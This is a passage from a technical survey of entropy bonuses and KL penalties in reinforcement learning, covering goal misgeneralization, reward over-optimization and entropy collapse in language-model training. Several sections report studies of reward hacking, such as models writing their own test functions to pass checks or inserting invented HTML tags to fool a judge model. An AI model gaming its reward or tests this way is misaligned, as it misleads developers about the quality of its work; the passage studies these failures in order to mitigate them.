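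The two goals must also allow equally random behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A policy that is optimal for the intended goal may still be suboptimal for the proxy. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the coin, but the proxy favours the one along the top of the level. Always taking the top route earns full reward, but using both routes equally earns the same reward plus an extra entropy bonus of τ log 2. The entropy term therefore counts against this proxy. It can do so only when the proxy is more restrictive than the intended goal, and "go right" allows the same routes as "get the coin".

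The argument also leaves open whether entropy affects which features the network learns. A more random policy encounters a wider variety of screens, which could make the coin stand out more or less than the wall. Only an experiment can settle this. Langosco and colleagues, Suau and colleagues, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues all kept the entropy coefficient fixed within each task, so their results can't show whether changing it changes the goal.

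An experiment with a different remedy supports the main argument. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in the cheese maze for two-thirds of its 75 million steps. They then recorded its behaviour in mazes with the cheese in random places and used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to choose between runs. They trained a reward model on 1,800 of these comparisons and used its output as the reward for the remaining steps, which took place in the original mazes.

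The new reward improved performance on randomly placed cheese for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because the reward penalized going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere and training never included such a case. An entropy term is less likely to help there, because it contains no information about cheese or corners.

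### Finding levels where the goals differ

Ordinary training may still produce a policy that pursues the proxy if levels that separate the two goals are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy loses a substantial amount of reward, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum. If α is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy on every level.

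For example, let α be 2% and ε be 0.05. A policy that earns 1 in every ordinary level and 0 in every distinguishing level averages 0.98, well within the tolerance. The same policy earns 0 if every level after deployment is a distinguishing one.

An entropy term could raise or lower ε. It can help training escape poor solutions, as in Ahmed and colleagues' grid, but it also sacrifices some return to keep the policy random.

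Randomness can also make the rare levels more informative. An agent that always runs right gets no reward from a coin above its path unless it touches the coin by accident. If 1% of levels have such a coin and the agent touches it in 10% of them, there is one useful success in every 1,000 episodes. Adding enough randomness to double the accident rate would give two, but so would doubling the share of these levels, without making the agent play worse in the others.

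Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching directly for informative levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks levels with high regret and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the coin in levels where it has been moved, its regret there is high, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent improves.

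If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level the adversary could choose. Its average regret is therefore also at most ε on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment.

The adversary has to maximize regret, because one that minimized the agent's return could choose unsolvable mazes, which give the agent nothing to learn from. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary performed badly in all of the paper's environments.

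The main experiments used three mazes on 13-by-13 grids. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the observation encoded the dish six times to make the agent more likely to rely on it. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and keys mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in the coin game may therefore not be enough in other tasks.

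The minimax-regret methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One adversary, PLR⊥, replays high-regret levels from a stored collection, and the other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of them. In the corner maze, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact maximum return for each level, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

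Calculating the exact best return required a program that could solve each maze, which engineers usually won't have for realistic tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate it with the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely got high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was unreliable there.

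The equal-return argument applies to these methods too. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, they failed unless the adversary could create some. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even in that case.

The entropy bonus didn't prevent ordinary training from producing a proxy goal. It also can't explain why minimax-regret training did better, because all the methods used the same entropy coefficient within each maze: 0.001 in the two cheese mazes and 0.01 in keys and chests. Minimax-regret training took more computing time, about 80 minutes per run in the cheese mazes instead of 40. Its extra protection also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, where a flawed reward may be least reliable.

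### Randomness and performance in new levels

Direct tests of randomness show a clear benefit, but for a different kind of generalization, which is how well agents play levels they haven't seen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the coin game to measure this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 500 levels for 512 million steps, some with a larger entropy bonus than the usual 0.01 and others with some of their actions replaced with random ones.

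Both changes improved scores in new levels by similar amounts, and by more than any other method Cobbe and colleagues tried, including penalties on large weights and random alterations to the images. They averaged these results over three runs and expected the benefit to vary considerably between games. They had little success combining the extra randomness with other regularizers.

The coin was at the far right in the test levels as well as the training levels, so an agent that had learned "go right" could get a perfect score. The experiment shows that randomness helped the agents' skills carry over to new levels, and transferable skills are one of the two conditions for goal misgeneralization. A stronger entropy term may therefore make an agent that has learned the proxy better at getting past obstacles while it pursues the wrong goal.

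Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, investigated why randomness helps. They measured how closely the direction of the policy gradient in training levels matched its direction in test levels. Random actions brought the two directions closer together, which made an update based on the training levels more likely to help in the test levels too. Random actions were associated with better test scores in the coin game. But this comparison also can't distinguish the two goals if the coin is always on the right.

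The benefit depended on other settings. Adding random actions narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked well. In an artificial task, a higher discount factor helped agents generalize in a noisy environment but hurt them in a noise-free one. An entropy coefficient that works well in one training setup may therefore do little in another, even on the same game.

High entropy doesn't guarantee good performance in new levels. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) measured the entropy of several kinds of agent in a dungeon game. Agents with a penalty on large weights generalized best and had the highest or nearly the highest entropy. But another kind of agent had similar entropy and a very different score. The best agents also had about the same entropy after training on 20 dungeons as on 40, although their scores in new dungeons differed. The paper concludes that randomness matters but some other factor must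 be involved.

Randomness could also raise test scores without changing what the agent has learned, by letting it try again. Suppose an agent without memory reaches an unfamiliar obstacle where it has to wait, but training has made it likely to jump. It stays stuck if it always jumps, but if it waits 5% of the time, it gets past after 20 tries on average. At the edge of a pit, though, one random step can end the episode. The best policy for unfamiliar levels is therefore random where the right action is unclear and mistakes only waste time, and close to deterministic where a mistake is fatal.

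A test of whether entropy changes the goal an agent learns needs to separate accidental successes from deliberate ones. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignored it would touch it anyway. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a moved coin slightly less often than this baseline.

The baseline has to be measured separately for each entropy coefficient, because a more random agent touches more coins by accident. Suppose an agent that can't see the coin touches it in 20% of levels with a small entropy bonus and 35% with a large one. If the ordinary agent misses the coin in 80% of levels with the small bonus and 65% with the large one, accidental contact explains the whole improvement.

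Deaths can distort the result too. Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralization only when the agent reached the end of the level without the coin, and recorded dying or getting stuck as a separate failure. If a large entropy bonus makes the agent fall into more pits, the agent will reach the end less often, and the measured rate of goal misgeneralization will fall even though the agent pursues the coin no more than before.

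## Entropy and KL penalties under a flawed reward

The coin and cheese agents learned proxy goals under a correct reward. When the reward is flawed, an entropy term could limit the damage by keeping the policy from fully maximizing that reward, but it could also help the agent find the flaw.

### One exploit among a thousand actions

Suppose an agent has a single choice among 1,000 actions. Of these, 999 are ordinary and earn 0. The last is an exploit, which earns 10 because of a bug in the reward function but is worth nothing to the designers. At inverse temperature β, the soft-optimal policy takes the exploit with probability

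e^(10β) / (e^(10β) + 999)

The agent takes the exploit 0.7% of the time at β = 0.2, 13% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 1. The share passes one half when 10β equals log 999, at about β = 0.69.

Making the exploit rarer helps little. With a million actions instead of a thousand, the threshold only doubles, to β = 1.38, and an exploit with a reward of 20 would lower it back to 0.69. Designers don't know how much reward an undiscovered exploit gives, so they can't tell which side of the threshold a given temperature is on.

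An entropy term also limits useful behaviour. Suppose the designers want one of the ordinary actions, and it earns 5. The exploit earns more, so with an entropy term it remains more likely than the wanted action at every temperature. A KL penalty can do better if the reference policy already favours the wanted action, as in the table, where it takes that action 10% of the time and the exploit 0.1%.

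| β | Entropy term: wanted action | Entropy term: exploit | KL penalty: wanted action | KL penalty: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 13% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 1.6% | 52% | 62% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 95% | 39% | 58% |
| 2 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With the KL penalty, the agent gets better at the intended task until β is about 0.7 and then gets worse, even though its supplied reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

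### How randomness helps an agent find exploits

These probabilities describe where training settles once the agent knows the reward for every action. A real agent first has to find the exploit by chance, which happens sooner when it acts more randomly. An agent that chooses evenly among the 1,000 actions tries the exploit once in 1,000 draws on average. An agent that chooses one ordinary action 99% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly, tries it about once in 100,000. Over 10,000 draws, the first agent is almost certain to find the exploit and the second has about a 10% chance, so early commitment protects the designers in this case.

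Annealing can let the agent learn about an exploit at high temperature and then adopt it at low temperature. At β = 0.2, the agent takes the exploit only 0.7% of the time, but that is enough to learn its reward. If the schedule then raises β to 1, the exploit comes to dominate the policy. An engineer who checked the policy only during the high-temperature phase would see almost no sign of the problem.

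Experiments with language models support the idea that wider sampling finds exploits sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 training runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function instead of a correct solution. The researchers defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited this loophole. Raising the number of samples per problem from 16 towards 64 could make the onset earlier.

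A step with more samples per problem is more likely to include an exploit. Suppose the model exploits the loophole in one answer in 1,000. With the usual 16 problems per step, the chance that a step includes an exploit is 23% at 16 samples per problem and 64% at 64 samples per problem. But Deng and colleagues measured onset in steps, and the larger steps contain four times as much data, so onset at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer samples.

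The onset of hacking depended on the order of the training problems as well as on how often the model exploited the loophole before training. Starting with easy problems brought hacking on earlier than many other orders did, perhaps because correct answers to the hard problems at the end were too rare to compete with the exploit. Orders that the researchers picked with a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. An engineer can therefore delay an exploit without changing the entropy term.

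*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on which bias in the reward the model could exploit. Biases that rarely appeared alongside good answers early in training took longer to exploit, which the paper attributes to the extra exploration needed to discover them. Neither study varied an entropy coefficient, so it is still an inference that an entropy term speeds up discovery.

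### How often harder optimization backfires

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used temperature to control how hard a policy optimizes a flawed reward. They generated small grids, trees and random environments, drew a true reward and an unrelated one for each, and mixed the two in different proportions to make flawed rewards. They calculated the policy at a range of temperatures, using both maximum-entropy returns and a simpler rule that applies softmax to ordinary optimal values.

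Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell as optimization got stronger in 19.3% of 30,400 results. In the rest, the strongest optimization gave at least as much true reward as any weaker setting, so a high temperature would have lowered the reward without preventing a decline. They calculated the policies directly instead of training agents by trial and error, so their figures don't reflect how randomness affects an agent's chance of finding exploits.

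Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by a vector η that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is then a linear function of η, and the possible vectors form a many-sided solid. Optimization at first moves the policy roughly in the direction of the supplied reward, which also improves the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward.

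This suggests a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the supplied and true rewards is at most θ, training should stop at the first policy i for which

[J(π_{i+1}) − J(π_i)] / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin(θ) ‖MR‖

Here J is the supplied return and MR is the part of the supplied reward R that affects how policies rank. The left side is the gain in supplied return per unit of distance moved, and ‖MR‖ is its largest possible value. For θ = 30°, training should stop once the gain falls below half that maximum.

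The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. Like the robust sets, it requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the reward is, and its guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ.

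### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment on over-optimization in language models, which used models from the GPT-3 series. The researchers needed a true reward they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

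The true score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, it followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. Adding a KL penalty did not raise this curve. Policies at the same KL distance had the same true score whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty only made training stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, but warn that the result may depend heavily on other training settings.

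*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so staying close to the reference doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended features. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and included the amount of preference data in their formula.

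Newer experiments have given conflicting results on how much a KL penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. All the policies showed similar reward hacking, as judged by a stronger model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a large benefit in one setting and a cost in another. They trained small models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards either from fixed rules that check the answer and its format or from a weak language model acting as judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

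| | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty mostly prevented this in the larger model, but it lowered the smaller model's performance by 8 percentage points when the reward came from rules. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients, did better in every column of the results table without tying the policy to a reference. The rationale is that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot.

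In another experiment, they trained models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The KL penalty still raised the final win rate, from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, so in that setup it added a benefit beyond that of their stopping rule.

A KL penalty is weakest when the exploit looks like ordinary output. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models trained to write code for a number puzzle hacked the reward more than 96% of the time at every KL setting. The hacked programs reused many of the reference model's tokens and patterns, so the KL penalty on them was small. Also training a second network to compare the model's outputs with human examples reduced hacking to 1%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but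 not in which direction.

As with the levers, the penalty preserves the reference model's mixture of honest and hacked answers when both earn the same reward. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone made hacked answers rarer, but a strong KL penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and *Magistral* (2025) reports that the penalty mainly hindered training.

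### Entropy terms in language-model training

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared an entropy term with a KL penalty. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using a learned reward model. They included both terms in the reward in the same way, except that they divided the entropy term by the length of the summary so that the model couldn't increase it by writing more.

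At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes quickly over-optimized with the entropy term, whatever its coefficient, while training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained well, but it did just as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized at every coefficient. Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimized ones.

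Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term acts when a policy drifts. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls it back. An entropy term gives more reward to outputs the policy rarely produces, whether or not they are sensible text. Spreading probability over the ordinary actions was safe in the example with 1,000 actions because those actions were harmless, but in language most strings of words are nonsense.

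The researchers also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewarded low entropy. This prevented over-optimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the entropy term itself contributed to the problem. The reversal did not work for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimization. They ran each setting only once and describe the link between entropy and reward hacking as correlational.

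Entropy can be the flawed reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers training on a reward calculated from the model's token entropy, with no check on whether its code was correct. Training collapsed, and accuracy in two of the settings fell from a peak of about 15% to about 13%. With a KL penalty, the model collapsed into very short answers instead of maximum-length ones, and final accuracy did not improve.

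### Errors with heavy tails

An exploit that the reference policy takes with a small probability q tends to dominate the trained policy when its reward exceeds roughly τ log(1/q). A low q is therefore enough protection only if rarer exploits don't earn too much more reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where rarer exploits do earn much more.

Kwa and colleagues write the supplied reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx) for every k above zero. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high supplied reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true value is no better than the reference policy's.

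The proof works by shifting a little probability to extreme errors. Suppose the average error is zero under the reference policy, and a new policy produces errors above t with probability 1/t. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more for any large t. If errors above t have probability t⁻³ under the reference policy, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. If they have probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence stays close to 1. With a heavy tail, exploits can therefore become rarer and more extreme, so that the KL divergence approaches zero while the reward gain remains.

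The result is better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, the true value obtained grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre outputs have errors, and those errors vary more than the true value does. Selecting the outputs with the highest supplied rewards then yields mediocre ones, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

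To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, so not heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models were small by current standards, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Gao and colleagues' models over-optimized anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors in real reward models depend on the true value.

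Capping the reward rules out heavy tails but can create a new flaw. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one.

### Penalizing unusual states instead of unusual actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the usual KL penalty. They compare how often the policies reach each state and take each action there, instead of only comparing their action probabilities. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

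χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s,a) / μ_ref(s,a) − 1 ]

where μ(s,a) is the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a.

Small changes in action can add up to large changes in state. In a simulated diabetes task, the supplied reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps its action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual glucose levels discourages this drift.

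Their theorem assumes that the supplied and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measure each policy's improvement over the reference in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) [ supplied improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the supplied return must improve by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. At r = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.44. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give such a guarantee in general.

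They tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
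| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. In the insulin task, almost all the additional gain came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. In the tomato grid, the choice of divergence mattered more, and the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. These results use the coefficient that gave each method the best true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

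Comparing states adds nothing for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. It matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Comparing states also requires a second network to estimate how unusual each state is.

Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing states doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem if the penalty still uses KL divergence. The χ² divergence works better. In the earlier example with a tail of t⁻³, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.08 at t = 100 has a χ² divergence of about 100, which rises to about 10,000 at t = 10,000. A policy can't raise its average error by more than √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. This limit holds even for heavy tails, as long as that standard deviation is finite.

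## Managing entropy when training language models

Without a KL penalty, a language model's entropy often falls close to zero early in reinforcement learning. The model then answers each problem in nearly the same way every time, and further training barely improves it. Several remedies keep entropy up, but higher entropy doesn't always mean a better model or a wider range of approaches.

### Token entropy

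A language model's actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the model's answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.9 nats, but real values are far lower. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.37 nats for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before reinforcement learning, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.4 tokens.

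Average token entropy doesn't show which choices matter. Suppose one model chooses evenly between two methods of solving an equation with its first token, then writes the other 199 tokens with no randomness. Its average entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.003 nats per token. A second model always uses the same method, but at half of the 200 positions it chooses evenly between two interchangeable words. Its average is 0.35 nats per token, a hundred times higher.

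Token entropy can also stay high when a model has stopped responding to the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the total variety of a model's reasoning Z over prompts X into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) measures the variety among answers to the same prompt, and token entropy tracks it. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If I(X;Z) falls to zero while H(Z|X) stays high, the model writes varied text that would suit any other prompt equally well, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse.

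### How training uses up entropy

Much of this research concerns training on checkable rewards, where a program compares the model's answer with a reference or runs its code against tests. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

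This creates a loop like the one in the bandit examples. As the model's most likely answer becomes more likely, more groups have identical rewards and fewer contain an alternative worth reinforcing. Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over an answer, so a model with almost no entropy left gets almost no gradient to learn from.

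A short calculation shows when entropy falls. Take one position in the text and treat the logit θ_a of each token (its score before the softmax) as a free parameter. The derivative of entropy is

dH/dθ_a = −π(a) L(a), where L(a) = log π(a) + H

L(a) is positive for tokens that are more likely than average on a log scale, and negative for the rest. If an update changes the logits by Δθ_a, then to first order

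ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π(a) L(a) Δθ_a = −Cov( log π(a), Δθ_a )

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. This is the central result of Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. A policy-gradient step of size α changes each logit by α π(a) A(a), which gives

ΔH ≈ −α Σ_a π(a)² A(a) L(a)

Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantage and rises when unlikely ones do. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the expected change in entropy is −0.036α when only the first is correct and +0.033α when only the second is. A model learning a less likely answer therefore gains entropy at first, then loses it once that answer becomes the most likely one. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in practice, as one would expect if a pretrained model's most likely answers are usually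 right.

Entropy can also fall by chance, as in the Pólya urn, even when every answer earns the same reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer. The average update is zero, but each update is random, and this randomness lowers expected entropy under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. The same result holds with a reward of −1 for every answer.

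### The fitted relation between entropy and score

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to training runs with no entropy control:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula predicts a maximum score of b − a, reached when the model's entropy falls to zero. The study covered 11 models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in score. For a model whose entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero, the formula also predicts 76% of the gain after a 73% fall in entropy.

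Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy. Later experiments suggest that this relationship isn't fixed. When Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to keep entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and eventually exceeded that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives a similar formula for entropy change but concludes that such changes aren't directly related to performance. The curve Cui and colleagues fitted describes training without intervention, so it can't predict the effect of raising entropy.

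### Entropy bonuses and large vocabularies

The ordinary entropy bonus improves language-model training little or not at all. Shen compared GRPO with and without the bonus in two settings, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The bonus raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.0% to 45.2% in one setting and from 61.6% to 62.5% in the other.

Shen's explanation is that a language model has too many possible answers and too few good ones. If training with a bonus of weight τ stops where the gradient is no larger than ε, the shortfall in reward is at most

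ε² / (2τC) + τ log(N_all / N_best)

C depends on the policy, N_all is the number of possible answers and N_best is the number of optimal ones. The bonus helps by shrinking the first term as τ grows, but it also adds the second term. With τ = 0.002 and one optimal sequence, the second term is 0.28 for a game with four possible moves at each of 100 steps. For a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 150,000, it is 2.4. Rewards only range from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

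Shen also tested the bonus in an artificial task with 100,000 actions, because an upper bound doesn't prove that the bonus fails. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that after a real model was trained with a plain bonus, its distribution over the first token was nearly uniform, and many of the most probable tokens were meaningless.

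Shen's remedy, AEnt, calculates the entropy for the bonus after dropping the least likely tokens (the clamping setting was 33% in one experiment and 25% in the other) and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It raises the bonus's coefficient when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range. AEnt averaged 46.8% and 64.4% in the two experiments, about two to three percentage points above plain GRPO. In the first experiment, it matched GRPO's best score after 35 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for GRPO, but took 69 to reach its own best.

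### Clipping and numerical precision

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, it tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio passes 1 + ε_high for a token with positive advantage, or drops below 1 − ε_low for one with negative advantage, that token stops contributing to the gradient. ε_high and ε_low are both usually 0.2.

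The upper limit is proportionally the same for every token, but it mainly holds back unlikely ones, whose growth would raise entropy. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% per batch, while a token at 90% can rise to nearly 100% without reaching its limit of 108%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the pattern by removing one limit at a time, and finds that suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

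A fixed higher limit can raise entropy too much. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Models trained with DAPO kept much more, but in some runs their entropy rose out of control. Their method ADAPO multiplies ε_high by 1.05 when entropy is below its initial value and by 0.95 when it is above, keeping ε_high between 0.2 and 0.32. A second method, REPO, subtracts a multiple of L(a) from each token's advantage, which favours rare tokens. One version of REPO is equivalent to an entropy bonus but uses less memory because it needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Both methods scored higher than the algorithms they modify.

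Petrenko and colleagues also traced some collapses to rounding. Much training software stores log-probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent the log-probability of a token with 1% probability only to the nearest 0.03. The ratio for such a token can therefore be off by about 3%. On average the error pushes ratios up, so tokens reach the upper limit too often and the lower limit too rarely, which lowers entropy. When the researchers calculated the ratios in full precision and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, a DAPO run that had collapsed gained entropy instead. They conclude that some published collapses may have been numerical artefacts.

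A simpler option is to make only one update per batch, so that the data always come from the current policy. In their experiments, such an algorithm kept considerably more entropy than GRPO. With the precision fixes, it also gave their best result, completing 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the harder ones on AppWorld, a test of tool use. This approach is slower because the system can't generate new answers while it updates the model.

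### Control by covariance

Cui and colleagues use their formula to find the tokens that lower entropy most. For each token in a batch they calculate

c_t = (log π(a_t) − mean log π) × (A_t − mean A)

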